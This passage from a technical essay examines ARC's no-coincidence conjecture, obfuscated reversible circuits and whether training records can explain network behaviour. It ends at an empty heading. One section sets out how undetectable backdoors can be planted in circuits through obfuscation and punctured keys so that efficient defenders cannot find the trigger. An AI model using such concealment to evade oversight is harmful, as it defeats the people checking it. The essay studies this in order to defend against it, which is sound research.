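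The result is still one-to-one. It has property P unless some input and its three neighbors all had outputs ending in n zeros. For one input the probability of this is about 2⁻⁴ⁿ, and there are 2²ⁿ inputs to worry about, so the method fails with probability of about 2⁻²ⁿ. A tester who can only submit strings would have to stumble on one of the exchanges, and each query has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of doing so. (Building this into a reversible circuit with no spare wires takes more care. The trick with Barrington's theorem that Jordan used for circuit equivalence should work if short formulas can compute the original shuffle.)

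If pseudorandom permutations of this kind exist, no efficient verifier can succeed just by running the circuit on inputs it chooses. This would ease ARC's worry that a "clever sampling-based verifier" might make its conjecture trivially true, as happened with its first draft.

### The version without advice

A verifier can read the circuit's gates as well as run the circuit. In the construction just described, those gates would include the ones that make the exchanges. Canetti and colleagues stress this difference between running a circuit and having its description. Anyone who has a small circuit knows that it doesn't compute a typical shuffle, since nearly all shuffles require large circuits.

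Ruling out every verifier that gets no advice requires a stronger assumption. Suppose that an efficient sampler outputs circuits that all have property P, and that no efficient algorithm can distinguish their descriptions from those of random circuits. (Cryptographers would try to make such circuits by obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide how it works.) A verifier without advice that is both complete and sound would have to accept all of the sampler's circuits but at most 1% of random circuits. It would therefore distinguish the two kinds of circuit, which contradicts the assumption.

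Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can separate the circuits with property P from 99% of random circuits. This refutes the claim that the verifier could work without advice, but that claim is much stronger than ARC's.

Gowers's conjecture isn't enough to justify the assumption, because it concerns testers who can't see the gates. Canetti and colleagues propose an assumption, called split-circuit pseudorandomness, about circuits whose gates are visible. Given any circuit, one can pick a much longer one at random from all those of a given length that compute the same shuffle. Their assumption implies, roughly, that this long circuit looks the same as one made by joining two random-looking halves, each of which hides its part of the computation. They warn that the assumption might be impossible to refute efficiently even if it is false, since nobody knows how to sample the circuits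 it is about. *How to Encrypt with Random Reversible Circuits* (Canetti, Luo and Zhang, 2026) still relies on it.

*On optimal heuristic randomized semidecision procedures, with application to proof complexity* (Hirsch and Itsykson, 2009) had already defined something very similar to ARC's weakening of NP = coNP, which ARC had thought was new. The paper's version, called a heuristic proof system, is a verifier that accepts every true statement when given some proof, and accepts only a small fraction of the false statements drawn from a given distribution. It differs from ARC's version mainly in that it may use randomness and lets the user set the permitted fraction to 1/d for any d, though it takes more time as d grows. ARC's version only requires d = 100.

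Hirsch and Itsykson also consider algorithms that get no proof, and show that one of them is as fast as any other, up to polynomial factors. This algorithm runs a growing list of candidate algorithms in parallel. When a candidate accepts a statement, the algorithm tests that candidate on many random false statements, and accepts the original statement only if the candidate rarely accepts the false ones. If their result carries over to circuits, refuting the no-advice version for every error level means showing that this one algorithm is slow. The method doesn't extend to verifiers with advice, because checking whether such a verifier wrongly accepts a circuit would require trying every possible advice string.

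### Why the seed rescues the conjecture

The sampler's circuits do not refute the conjecture, because the verifier gets advice. The advice can list the random bits that produced the circuit, and the verifier can rerun the sampler on them to check that it outputs the same circuit. This verifier accepts only circuits with property P, which make up at most about 2⁻ⁿ of random circuits, so it is sound. The same approach works for any published method of generating such circuits.

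The same trick works against every ordinary pseudorandom generator. A test with advice can take a seed as its advice and accept if the seed produces the string being tested. It accepts every output of the generator but at most half of all strings, and far fewer if the generator stretches its seed by many bits.

A nondeterministic test accepts a circuit if some advice makes it accept, and every verifier in ARC's sense is a test of this kind. A refutation therefore requires that even a test given the best possible advice about each circuit cannot distinguish the circuits with property P from random ones.

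### Demi-bits and super-bits

In 1997 Steven Rudich defined pseudorandomness against nondeterministic tests in a way that doesn't immediately fail. In his definition, the test must certify that a string is random, rather than that it came from the generator. A seed doesn't help with this, because it can only prove that the string came from the generator.

Tzameret and Zhang (2023), in *Stretching Demi-Bits and Nondeterministic-Secure Pseudorandomness*, give his two definitions. In both, G is an efficient generator with a seed of n bits and a longer output, and D is a nondeterministic test of size s:

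- G produces **super-bits** if no D accepts random strings more often than outputs of G by a margin of at least 1/s.
- G produces **demi-bits** if no D accepts at least 1/s of random strings while rejecting every output of G.

Each condition must hold for every s up to 2^(n^c), for some constant c > 0. Breaking demi-bits is harder because the test must reject every output of G, so every generator of super-bits also produces demi-bits. Nobody has proved that either kind exists. Rudich's candidate for super-bits relies on the difficulty of the subset-sum problem, which is to find numbers in a list that add up to a given total.

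No generator of demi-bits can output only circuits with property P. Almost every random circuit has a hit, and a test can take that hit as advice and check it. Such a test accepts nearly all random circuits and none with property P, which breaks the generator.

Super-bits do imply something about verifiers like ARC's. Let G be a generator that produces super-bits and whose output is twice as long as its seed. For any string y of the output length, some ordinary circuit takes a seed and outputs 1 exactly when G maps that seed to y. ARC's hardness construction converts this circuit into a reversible circuit, D(y), which has property P exactly when y is not an output of G.

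Hardly any strings are outputs of G, so a complete verifier must accept D(y) for almost every y. If it rejected D(y) for a noticeable share of G's outputs y, it would accept random strings more often than outputs of G, which would break the super-bits. So it must also accept D(y) for nearly all outputs of G, even though none of these circuits has property P.

Therefore, if super-bits exist, every complete verifier is wrong about nearly all the circuits in some efficiently samplable family. This would refute ARC's conjecture if the conjecture required soundness on that family, but it only requires soundness on random reversible circuits. A verifier can accept every D(y) because of its unusual shape without violating that requirement, as it can with all circuits from ARC's hardness construction.

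This argument would work against ARC's conjecture only if random reversible circuits took the place of the circuits that come from the generator's outputs. That would require a source of circuits with property P such that every nondeterministic test accepts random circuits nearly as often as it accepts circuits from the source. No known result about super-bits or demi-bits provides such a source.

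It isn't obvious that such a source could be efficient, since the verifier can take its random bits as input. One of two ways around this is a source that almost always produces circuits with property P but can, with unlikely random bits, produce more than 1% of all random circuits. The random bits would then no longer distinguish circuits with P from random ones, just as a string picked at random in Rudich's setting could happen to be an output of G.

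The other is a sampler that the verifier doesn't have time to run. For example, a verifier limited to n⁵ steps can't run a sampler that needs n¹⁰. Tzameret and Zhang call this the "complexity-theoretic regime", in contrast to the "cryptographic regime", where the test has enough time to run the sampler. Ordinary pseudorandomness against nondeterministic tests is possible in the complexity-theoretic regime. Each such sampler would fool only the verifiers that are too slow to run it, so a refutation of this type would need a slower sampler each time the verifier's time limit was raised.

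### Statements without short proofs

Research on proof complexity generators concerns statements that have no short proofs. A proof system here is a polynomial-time verifier that accepts some proof of every true statement and no proof of any false one. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (Ren, Wang and Zhong, 2025) defines a proof complexity generator against a proof system as an efficient function G from short strings to longer ones such that, for every string y, the system has no polynomial-length proof that y is not an output of G.

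This is a stronger requirement than the one for demi-bits, which allows short proofs for a small fraction of strings. But Ren and colleagues showed that demi-bits with enough stretch suffice to build such a generator against any given proof system. They find this surprising because it turns statements that are hard to prove on average into statements that are all hard to prove.

Li, Ren and Zhong (2026), in *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator*, found a still simpler method, which is to keep only a random selection of the output bits. Call a string hard if the system has no short proof that it isn't an output of G, and suppose that at least half of all strings are hard. By a lemma of Pajor from 1985, for at least half of the possible selections of positions, every pattern of bits at those positions occurs in some hard string. If the shortened generator uses such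 a selection, a short proof that some pattern is not one of its outputs would give a short proof that a hard string containing the pattern is not an output of G, contradicting the string's hardness.

Proof complexity generators are relevant to the conjecture because "y is not an output of G" and "this circuit has property P" are both statements that no input does a certain thing. The construction of D(y) turns one into the other, so a proof complexity generator gives circuits that have property P but no short proof of it in the proof system.

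Even so, they count as explained in ARC's sense, because a verifier can accept them from their shape alone. Proof complexity generators defeat verifiers that are allowed no errors, but a refutation has to defeat verifiers that are allowed to err on 1% of random circuits.

In another respect, a refutation requires less than a proof complexity generator, which must make the statement hard to prove for every y. For a refutation, each verifier only has to miss one circuit with property P at each of infinitely many sizes.

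A refutation also has to rule out all verifiers, whereas most research on these generators concerns one proof system at a time. *On the existence of strong proof complexity generators* (Krajíček, 2022) studies the conjecture that a single generator is hard for all proof systems. Li and colleagues cite evidence against this conjecture when the generator and the proof system each use one fixed algorithm for all sizes. If a proof system may instead store extra information for each size, it can store one string that G never outputs and take as an axiom that G never outputs it, much as a verifier can store a copy of a troublesome circuit.

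## Why obfuscated circuits are not counterexamples

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but its code no longer shows how. Programmers have used obfuscators for decades to protect software from copying. These tools rename variables and move instructions around, and according to Canetti and colleagues, people have always eventually undone the changes. Cryptographers want obfuscators whose changes nobody can undo.

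Obfuscating a circuit can hide why it has property P, but this does not refute the conjecture, because a record of the obfuscation can serve as the advice. P depends only on which output a circuit gives for each input, so obfuscation preserves it. For example, a row of NOT gates plainly has P, and it would still have P after being scrambled until the reason was no longer visible.

### What an obfuscator can hide

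Ideally, obfuscated code would reveal nothing that someone couldn't learn by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs. Cryptographers call this black-box obfuscation. In 2001, Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve it for all programs.

Their proof uses programs that contain two long random passwords, a and b. Such a program has two modes. In the first, it outputs b if the input is a, and zeros otherwise. In the second, the input is itself a program, which it runs on a, and it outputs 1 if the result is b. Someone who can only submit inputs will never guess a, so they see nothing but zeros. Someone who has the code, however scrambled, can set it to the first mode, feed it to the second mode and get a 1. (Circuits need an extra trick, because a circuit's description is longer than its input.)

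Cryptographers therefore settled for a weaker notion, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It only requires that if two circuits have the same size and behavior, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. On its own, iO guarantees very little. If P = NP, an obfuscator could satisfy the definition by replacing each circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size and behavior. But together with one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, iO is enough to build public-key encryption and almost everything else cryptographers want.

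The first proposals for general-purpose iO date from 2013, and attackers broke many of the early ones. In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed iO from well-studied assumptions. In constructions like theirs, the obfuscated program is a compressed store of small programs that each work for a single input. To run it on an input, you unpack the small program for that input and run that. Canetti and colleagues say this takes so much time and memory that general obfuscation remains purely theoretical.

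The definition of iO only compares circuits that behave identically. A circuit with property P and a typical random circuit behave differently, so iO doesn't imply that a verifier couldn't distinguish them. An obfuscator could begin every circuit it outputs with the same recognizable pattern of gates that cancel out, and still satisfy the definition. A verifier could then accept every circuit that begins with this pattern.

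An obfuscated circuit threatens the conjecture only if it looks like a random reversible circuit, including having the same dimensions. Under the definition of a random circuit that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests, soundness applies only to circuits with n² layers, so a verifier may accept every circuit with a different number of layers.

### Obfuscation by small local changes

The proposal by Canetti and colleagues comes closest to what a refutation would need, because it turns reversible circuits into reversible circuits on the same wires. The obfuscator repeatedly makes small random changes that preserve the circuit's behavior. This is inspired by statistical mechanics, in which collisions between molecules spread heat through a gas until no sign of the starting arrangement is left.

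Reversible circuits suit this method. In Canetti and colleagues' circuits, each gate either flips one wire or leaves it alone, depending on the values of two others. Applying the same gate twice in a row has no net effect, so one can insert a pair of identical gates anywhere. The final circuit is longer than the original by a factor polynomial in the number of wires and the desired level of security.

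Canetti and colleagues offer the local changes as a candidate for the more modest task of obfuscating random circuits of limited length, but they don't prove that the changes hide everything. They then show how to extend such an obfuscator to arbitrary circuits, by obfuscating single gates and joining the results into longer and longer pieces.

The security proof for this second stage depends on the paper's assumption of split-circuit pseudorandomness, which concerns long circuits picked at random from all those with a given behavior. If the assumption holds, the result is stronger than iO, because any part of the obfuscated circuit that isn't too large reveals essentially nothing about the original's structure or behavior.

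### Scrambling a row of NOT gates

The plain explanation for a row of 3n NOT gates is that each of the last n wires passes through one NOT gate and nothing else. A single local change can make this useless. Take n = 1, with three wires a, b and c, and replace the three NOT gates with these four gates:

1. Flip c if b is 1.
2. Flip b.
3. Flip c if b is 1.
4. Flip a.

The value of b differs between steps 1 and 3, so exactly one of those steps flips c. The circuit still flips all three wires, but no NOT gate acts on c any more. After millions of changes like this on hundreds of wires, you'd be unlikely to see from the gates that the circuit flips every bit.

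But the advice can list the changes. The obfuscator is a sampler that only outputs circuits with property P, so the method used for ordinary pseudorandom generators works here too. The advice is the sampler's random bits, or coins, and the verifier reruns the sampler on them. This works no matter how well the obfuscation hides the changes.

For n = 100, the circuit has 300 wires and, in ARC's format, a million gates. A toy obfuscator might start from the row of NOT gates and make ten million local changes, each applying one of 16 rules at one of about a million places. Recording each change takes 20 bits for the place and 4 for the rule, so the advice is 240 million bits, or 30 megabytes. A computer could replay the changes quickly, whereas checking property P directly would take 2²⁰⁰ runs of the circuit. The verifier would accept at most about one in 10³⁰ random circuits.

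You may doubt that a list of coins explains anything. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano and colleagues suggest a rough way to score explanations. The score is the logarithm of the fact's probability given the explanation, minus the explanation's length, because each step may itself be a coincidence. By this measure, checking every input is a bad explanation of why a circuit always outputs 1, because the success of all 2ⁿ checks is as surprising as the fact it is meant to explain.

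The list of coins explains property P much better. Without an explanation, P at n = 100 has probability e^(−2¹⁰⁰), or about 1.8 × 10³⁰ bits of surprise. The coins replace this with 2.4 × 10⁸ bits, and no step is a coincidence because each rule preserves the circuit's behavior. A full list of the relevant inputs and outputs would take far more bits than the surprise it is supposed to remove. Christiano and colleagues don't think their formula is exactly right, but these differences are too large for its details to matter.

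### Other starting circuits

The same approach works for any starting circuit that has a short proof of property P. Every obfuscated version of that circuit also has a short proof, consisting of the original circuit, its proof and the random coins used in the obfuscation.

Some circuits have property P but probably no short proof of it. The circuits in ARC's hardness construction leave the blocks x and y unchanged and flip z or not depending on A(x). A verifier can accept all of these circuits because of their shape. Obfuscation hides the shape but preserves the behavior, so the first 2n bits still come out unchanged. A random circuit leaves those bits unchanged on any given input with a probability of only about 2⁻²ⁿ. A verifier can therefore accept every circuit that the random coins used in the obfuscation show to be an obfuscated version of one with this shape, and remain sound.

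An explanation that depends only on how a circuit is written doesn't carry over to obfuscated versions of the circuit. Suppose a verifier accepts all circuits with far more NOT gates than usual, because they are rare. Anyone can turn a random circuit into such a circuit by inserting pairs of NOT gates that cancel, and an obfuscator with the right random choices might remove them. A verifier that also accepted all obfuscated versions of such circuits could therefore accept all random circuits.

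### What the argument requires

So far, the sampler has had to produce a circuit with property P every time. The argument can allow some failures if the sampler uses few coins. A sampler with k coins has at most 2ᵏ possible outputs. At n = 100, specifying the gates of a random circuit alone takes about 15.3 million bits, so a sampler with 15 million coins can reach at most one in about 2³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ random circuits. A verifier can therefore accept everything such a sampler produces, whether or not it has property P. This argument doesn't cover samplers with enough coins to reach more than 1% of random circuits.

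The verifier also needs a description of the sampler. The verifier's designer can build in any finite number of samplers, or the advice can include the sampler's code and a proof that everything it outputs has property P, much as a reader of ARC's post suggested. Such proofs should usually be easy for obfuscators, because an obfuscator's designer knows why each step preserves the circuit's behavior. A verifier that requires a proof would not cover a sampler that works for reasons nobody can prove, or one that is too slow for the verifier to rerun.

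Finally, the argument only shows that the advice has polynomial length. ARC's stronger guess is that advice nearly the same length as the circuit is enough. In the toy example, the circuit takes about 28 million bits, and the coins take almost nine times as many. If the obfuscator's number of steps grew with the square of the circuit's size, this gap would widen for larger circuits.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers an even stricter standard, under which the length of the explanation plus any remaining surprise may exceed the length of the statement and of the arguments against it by at most a constant. If that standard is right, many obfuscated circuits must have explanations much shorter than the list of their coins. Christiano and colleagues say only that some standard of this general type plausibly holds.

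### Circuits that nobody made

Only circuits that come from a sampler have coins. A circuit picked at random from all the million-gate circuits that flip all 300 of their bits, rather than made by scrambling a row of NOT gates, would also have property P. But nobody knows an efficient way to pick one, so there may be no coins to use as advice. Canetti and colleagues note that we have no feasible way to be sure even that a given circuit leaves every input unchanged.

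The no-coincidence principle should apply strongly to these circuits. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a heuristic chance of 1 in (2ᴺ)! that a random reversible circuit on N wires leaves every input unchanged. The chance that it flips every bit is the same. For N = 3 this is 1 in 40,320, and for N = 300 the denominator has too many digits to write out.

A chain of local changes that leads from the row of NOT gates to the given circuit would be good advice, even if nobody had ever made those changes. But unless NP equals coNP, some circuits that flip all their bits have no such chain of polynomial length. Jordan proved that deciding whether two reversible circuits are equivalent is as hard as any problem in coNP. If short chains always existed, you could prove that two circuits are equivalent by running one forwards and then the other backwards, adding a row of NOT gates, and giving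 the chain for the result. Every problem in coNP would then be in NP, and so the two classes would be equal.

The conjecture can still be true, because the circuits without short chains may have an unusual shape that a verifier can accept. There would be reason to doubt it if no test with advice could distinguish these circuits from random ones. Split-circuit pseudorandomness doesn't imply this, because it concerns tests without advice and compares circuits with the same behavior.

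Deliberately obfuscated networks wouldn't support Aaronson's suspicion that networks with the improbable property are inscrutable by default, because the random coins used to obfuscate them would supply an explanation. Support would have to come from networks that are just as hard to read but that nobody obfuscated.

### Explanations that exist but cannot be found

Obfuscation can still make an explanation impossible to find in practice. Suppose a sampler's circuits all have property P but look random to every efficient algorithm that gets no advice. Then no verifier can work without advice. No efficient algorithm can find advice that a sound verifier accepts for these circuits either, because combining that algorithm with the verifier would produce a verifier that needs no advice.

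So under that assumption, each of these circuits has a short explanation that no efficient algorithm can find from the circuit alone. Whoever ran the sampler can have that explanation by saving the random bits the sampler used.

Christiano and colleagues make a related argument in an appendix to *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. One can learn that a circuit always outputs 1 by testing it on random inputs, and this works as well on an obfuscated circuit as on any other. But they write that proving it efficiently requires undoing the obfuscation.

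The argument starts with a circuit C that takes m-bit inputs and always outputs 1. Let g be a one-way function that shuffles the strings of m + 1 bits, so that exactly one secret string maps to all zeros. A second circuit, C′, outputs 0 on an input z if g maps the string "0 followed by z" to all zeros, and otherwise does what C does. If the secret string starts with 1, C′ always outputs 1, so iO makes the obfuscated versions of C and C′ indistinguishable. If the secret string starts with 0, C′ outputs 0 on exactly one input.

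If g hides the first bit of the secret string, nobody can tell which case they are in, even from the unobfuscated C′. The obfuscated version of C is therefore indistinguishable from a circuit that fails on one hidden input. An efficient algorithm that could find a proof for the obfuscated C would tell the two circuits apart.

This limits what anyone can find from the obfuscated circuit alone, but a short proof still exists. It consists of C, a proof that C always outputs 1, and the random bits the obfuscator used. The argument also applies only to proofs. A verifier like ARC's could accept both circuits, since it may fail to detect a single hidden exception.

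### Backdoors

The same gap appears in backdoor defense, a problem closer to AI safety. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it misbehave on certain inputs, called triggers, and act normally otherwise. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game between an attacker who inserts a backdoor and a defender who tries to detect when an input triggers it.

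The attacker picks a function f with yes-or-no answers and a distribution of inputs. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. Next the attacker picks a second function, f*, that disagrees with f on the trigger and on at most a small fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives the full description of one function and one input, either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger. The defender has to say which case it is, and a random guess is right half the time.

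A defender with unlimited computing power can nearly always win if ε is small enough. The defender learns a replacement for the function from a small sample of its answers, which is unlikely to include any altered ones, and uses the replacement to predict the answer on the given input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and raises the alarm if the majority prediction differs from the function's actual answer.

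The defender's chance of winning approaches certainty exactly when ε becomes much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker may choose from. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

If one-way functions and iO exist, an efficient defender can't do this for polynomial-size circuits. The attacker takes a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, and obfuscates it to get f. To make f*, the attacker "punctures" the key, altering it so that it works on every input except the trigger and can't be used to learn anything about the output there. The attacker then writes the wrong output for the trigger into the circuit and obfuscates the result.

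A third circuit, built like f* but storing the right answer, helps explain why the defender can't tell f from f*. This circuit behaves exactly like f, so iO makes it indistinguishable from f. It differs from f* only in the stored bit, and someone who has only the punctured key can't tell the right bit from the wrong one. An efficient defender therefore does almost no better than guessing.

A defender with unlimited computing power would win this game almost every time, because the attack alters only one answer in 2ⁿ and the VC dimension of polynomial-size circuits is only polynomial. The circuit's description contains enough information to detect the trigger, but no efficient algorithm can extract it. Christiano and colleagues point out that detection becomes easy with the original key, because the defender can compute the right answer and compare it with the circuit's output. The key helps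 the defender in the same way that the coins help a verifier.

Backdoors are also easy to detect in very simple functions, such as decision trees. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf d steps deep receives one in 2ᵈ of them. A backdoor that changes very few answers must therefore put its trigger in a deep leaf. Random inputs rarely reach deep leaves if the tree has only polynomially many leaves, so the defender can flag any input that does. Checking the depth takes no longer than running the tree once.

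Between decision trees and general circuits, little is known. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether efficient defense is possible for Boolean formulas, which are circuits that use the result of each gate only once. One might hope to catch a backdoor in a formula by looking for gates that receive a very unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found an example that defeats this test without any cryptography. Let f output 1 when the last two of n bits are both 1, and let f* also output 1 when the first n − 1 bits are all 1. The two differ on a single input. For n = 4, one way to write f* is

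((x₁ or (x₄ and x₂)) and x₂ or (x₄ and x₃)) and x₃,

where "and" comes before "or". If you multiply out the brackets, you get "(x₁ and x₂ and x₃) or (x₄ and x₃)", which contains an obvious check for a run of 1s. For large n, that check almost never succeeds on random inputs, so it stands out when it does. In the nested version, every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight, however large n is. Here the explanation is merely out of sight, and rewriting the formula brings it back.

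Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their construction with indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), but find it much more plausible that a trained model is obfuscated in some informal sense. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir argued in 2022 that an attacker can plant undetectable backdoors in some types of machine learning models under standard cryptographic assumptions, though Aaronson reports that Gunn, Christ and Vafa have since pointed out technical issues with the paper. An ARC researcher expects standard mechanistic analysis to be hopeless in the worst case if someone deliberately obfuscates a network's weights. This is one reason ARC wants to watch networks while they train.

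## Whether the training process supplies the explanation

Every trained network comes from an efficient procedure, and whoever runs it can keep a record of the code, the training data and the random seed. The record plays the same part as an obfuscator's coins, because anyone who has it can repeat the training and get the same network. (In practice, chips round sums differently depending on the order in which they add, so an exact record must also fix that order. It must also include anything that reached the network from outside, such as search results.)

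### The record as advice

If every network that a fixed training procedure produces from a fixed dataset has some improbable property, such as low loss on that dataset, then the seed can serve as the advice. The verifier repeats the training with that seed and accepts if it gets the same weights.

This verifier is sound because a fixed procedure can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible networks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, for example, has 1.04 trillion weights, which take up about 1.7 × 10¹³ bits at 16 bits per weight. From a 256-bit seed, the procedure can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ of the possible settings of those bits, so a random setting has practically no chance of being one of them.

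The count assumes a fixed dataset. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 160,000. Each token takes a little over 17 bits, so the training text comes to about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 34 terabytes, which is 16 times the size of the weights. If the advice could include any text, there would be far more possible texts than networks, and almost any network might result from training on some contrived text. The verifier would then be sound only if training produced the improbable property no matter which text was used.

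So the record is formally valid advice, but using it takes a lot of computation and reveals very little. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as running the finished model. Repeating Kimi K2's training would therefore take as much computation as running it on 46 trillion tokens, and running it on a tiny fraction of those tokens would be enough to measure its average loss.

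### Properties that training does not ensure

Rare misbehavior is harder to measure. Suppose the same procedure, run with two seeds, gives one network that never behaves disastrously and another that does on one input in 10¹⁵. Training would probably not reveal the difference. Even if each of 15.5 trillion tokens were a separate test, the chance of encountering a bad input would be about 1.5%.

Both networks have complete training records, and a verifier that accepts everything the training procedure can produce will accept both. Such a verifier can still be sound, because soundness only requires it to reject 99% of random networks, and neither of these looks random. For safety, the relevant comparison is with the other networks that the same training could have produced.

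The obfuscator's coins explain an obfuscated circuit better than the training process explains a network, because the obfuscator's designer knows why each step preserves the circuit's behavior. A step of gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small batch of data. Nobody has a comparable reason to expect that step to preserve or improve the network's behavior on rare inputs.

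To be useful as an explanation, the training record would have to make the network's behavior easier to work out than it is from the weights alone. It isn't enough for the record to determine everything the network will do, because the weights already do that.

### Recording structure as training adds it

In 2026, an Alignment Research Center (ARC) researcher, who was not speaking for the whole organization, described a plan for this. ARC would monitor training, detect new structure as it enters the weights, and turn that structure into advice for an estimator. The estimator would use the advice and a description of the likely inputs to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically. The developer would then train the model to lower that estimate.

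Whenever the model learns a new fact, the advice should come to include it. Suppose a model discovers that certain chemicals would make refrigerators work better but ruin the ozone layer, and no human knows this. People reviewing the model's proposal to use these chemicals might see nothing wrong. An estimator whose advice included the fact should give a higher probability of catastrophe. The researcher expects the same to work for rules of thumb, such as which moves to consider when a Go board looks a certain way.

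The reason to start during training is that cryptography suggests nobody could extract all these facts from the finished model. The researcher thinks the training process probably still gives access to all of them.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* states a version of this hope, called "train and explain", as a semi-formal conjecture. A training algorithm T takes a random seed and outputs a network's weights. For every T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that takes the same seed and outputs an explanation, running for at most a constant factor longer than T. An estimator then receives the weights, the explanation and a question about the network's average output. If the estimator has time to run the network k times, its average squared error must be no larger than that of an estimate from k random samples. The estimator must also be mechanistic in ARC's sense.

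ARC picks the question at random because otherwise the explanation could contain the answer. ARC's main version of the principle concerns only whether explanations exist, and it limits their length in proportion to the size of the network.

The estimator couldn't use the raw training record within its time limit. If it had enough time to run Kimi K2 on a billion tokens, it still couldn't repeat the training, which takes about 46,000 times as much computation. E has to do the long computation beforehand and produce something the estimator can use quickly. If E took as long as T, it would double the computation needed for training, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

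Unlike the no-coincidence conjecture, train and explain also doesn't require the advice to be checkable. The conjecture's verifier must reject almost all random circuits, whatever advice it is given. The estimator can trust E, which is the developer's own program. For example, T might try a million random networks and keep the one with the highest average output. That output would be almost five standard deviations above the mean, but no structure in the network would explain it. E could observe the selection and report it, but it couldn't give a short proof. ARC thinks checking such claims could multiply the estimator's running time by the size of the network, which is about a trillion for Kimi K2.

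A refutation of the no-coincidence conjecture would not automatically refute train and explain, because the estimator has a different task from the verifier and E has access to the process that produced the network.

### Whether the explainer can keep up

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives an earlier argument that finding explanations might take no longer than training. It starts from the hope that an explanation needs no more parameters than the model. If that holds and training tried random models until one worked, a random search for the explanation would take no longer. If training instead made small random changes and kept the ones that helped, the argument would work only if each change to the model required an equally small change to the explanation. Gradient descent is harder to analyze, but ARC finds it very plausible that an argument for the second kind of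 search would extend to it.

However, explanations can be larger than models. In the Game of Life, cells in a grid turn on and off according to fixed rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but the explanation for some correlation between cells might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells.

Gliders, small patterns that move across the grid, suggest a way around this. They can produce a large correlation only if they appear often, and if they do, a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should find them. ARC therefore compares the difficulty of finding an explanation with the difficulty of both finding and running the model. It had neither a clear counterexample to this revised claim nor a strong argument for it.

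In 2026, Christiano gave a more concrete description of the target, saying that for a structured network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single explanation with roughly a trillion parameters that helps answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need another n bits of advice. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, he writes that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

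### Structure as compression

The ARC researcher's best guess is that advice should describe structure through some kind of compression. The starting point is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string x. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while a string of a million random bits typically has a complexity of about a million.

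But complexity alone doesn't measure structure, since a random string has high complexity and no structure to explain. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) discusses a measure called sophistication, which is meant to count only the non-random information. One describes x in two parts, first a set S that contains x, and then which member of S it is. The second part takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. For a small allowance c, the sophistication of x is

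soph_c(x) = the smallest K(S) such that K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c.

The condition requires the two-part description to be nearly as short as the shortest program for x.

For a million random bits, S can be the set of all strings of that length, which has a very short description. If every second bit instead copies the one before it and the rest are random, the complexity falls to about 500,000 bits, but the sophistication is still tiny because one short rule describes S. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* notes that some n-bit strings have sophistication close to n, so describing their structure takes almost as many bits as writing them out. ARC's limit on the length of explanations is high enough to allow even descriptions this long.

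Neither measure limits how long a program may run, and no algorithm can compute either in general. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, shows why running time matters for explanations. It learned chess, shogi and Go only by playing against itself, so the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce its weights.

This record is much smaller than the network. DeepMind's published design has 19 blocks with two main layers each, and each of those layers has 256 × 256 × 9 weights. That makes about 22 million weights, or 720 million bits at 32 bits per weight. If the program took 100 kilobytes, it and a 256-bit seed would total about 800,000 bits, about 1/900 the size of the weights. But Kimi K2's record is 16 times larger than its weights. A compressor would have to shrink the training text to about one bit per token for the text to be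 as small as the weights.

Without a time limit, AlphaZero's weights have low complexity. Their sophistication is low too, because S can be a set that contains only those weights. But the short program would have to play millions of games to produce them, and even then you wouldn't know how the network chooses a move.

Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, written Kᵗ(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps, where t can depend on the length of x. If t is too small for the program to repeat the training, the program has to store some of the results of the training. The ARC researcher suggests that the advice for AlphaZero might be a series of programs that starts with the short one, with each later program longer and faster than the one before. The last would be a program that simply prints the weights.

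The researcher also describes a distribution in which the unusual weights would be typical. This would connect trained networks to the random networks for which ARC already has some estimators. The advice would specify the distribution, and the estimator would treat the network as a random draw from it.

It isn't obvious how to define sophistication with a time limit, which the ARC researcher writes is done "analogously". *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) shows that the most direct analogue is useless because it gives every string essentially the same low value. The usual definition describes a string x by a program p and some data d, and counts only the length of p as structure. It requires p to halt on every input, which prevents p from being a general interpreter that reads everything else from d. But an interpreter with a time limit can stop when its time is up, so it always halts.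 It can then serve as p for any string, with all the structure contained in d and therefore not counted. The paper's own measure, epiplexity, avoids this by describing distributions of data instead of individual strings.

For a language model, the explanation must also cover facts that come from the training text. Asked about networks that mostly store a compressed copy of their data, Alignment Research Center staff wrote that the explanation would include regularities such as "Obama" usually following "Barack", which would be part of the reason for the low loss. Christiano expects the necessary facts to correspond, very roughly, to a subset of the model's parameters, so the advice wouldn't have to include the text itself.

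### Can a digest replace the record?

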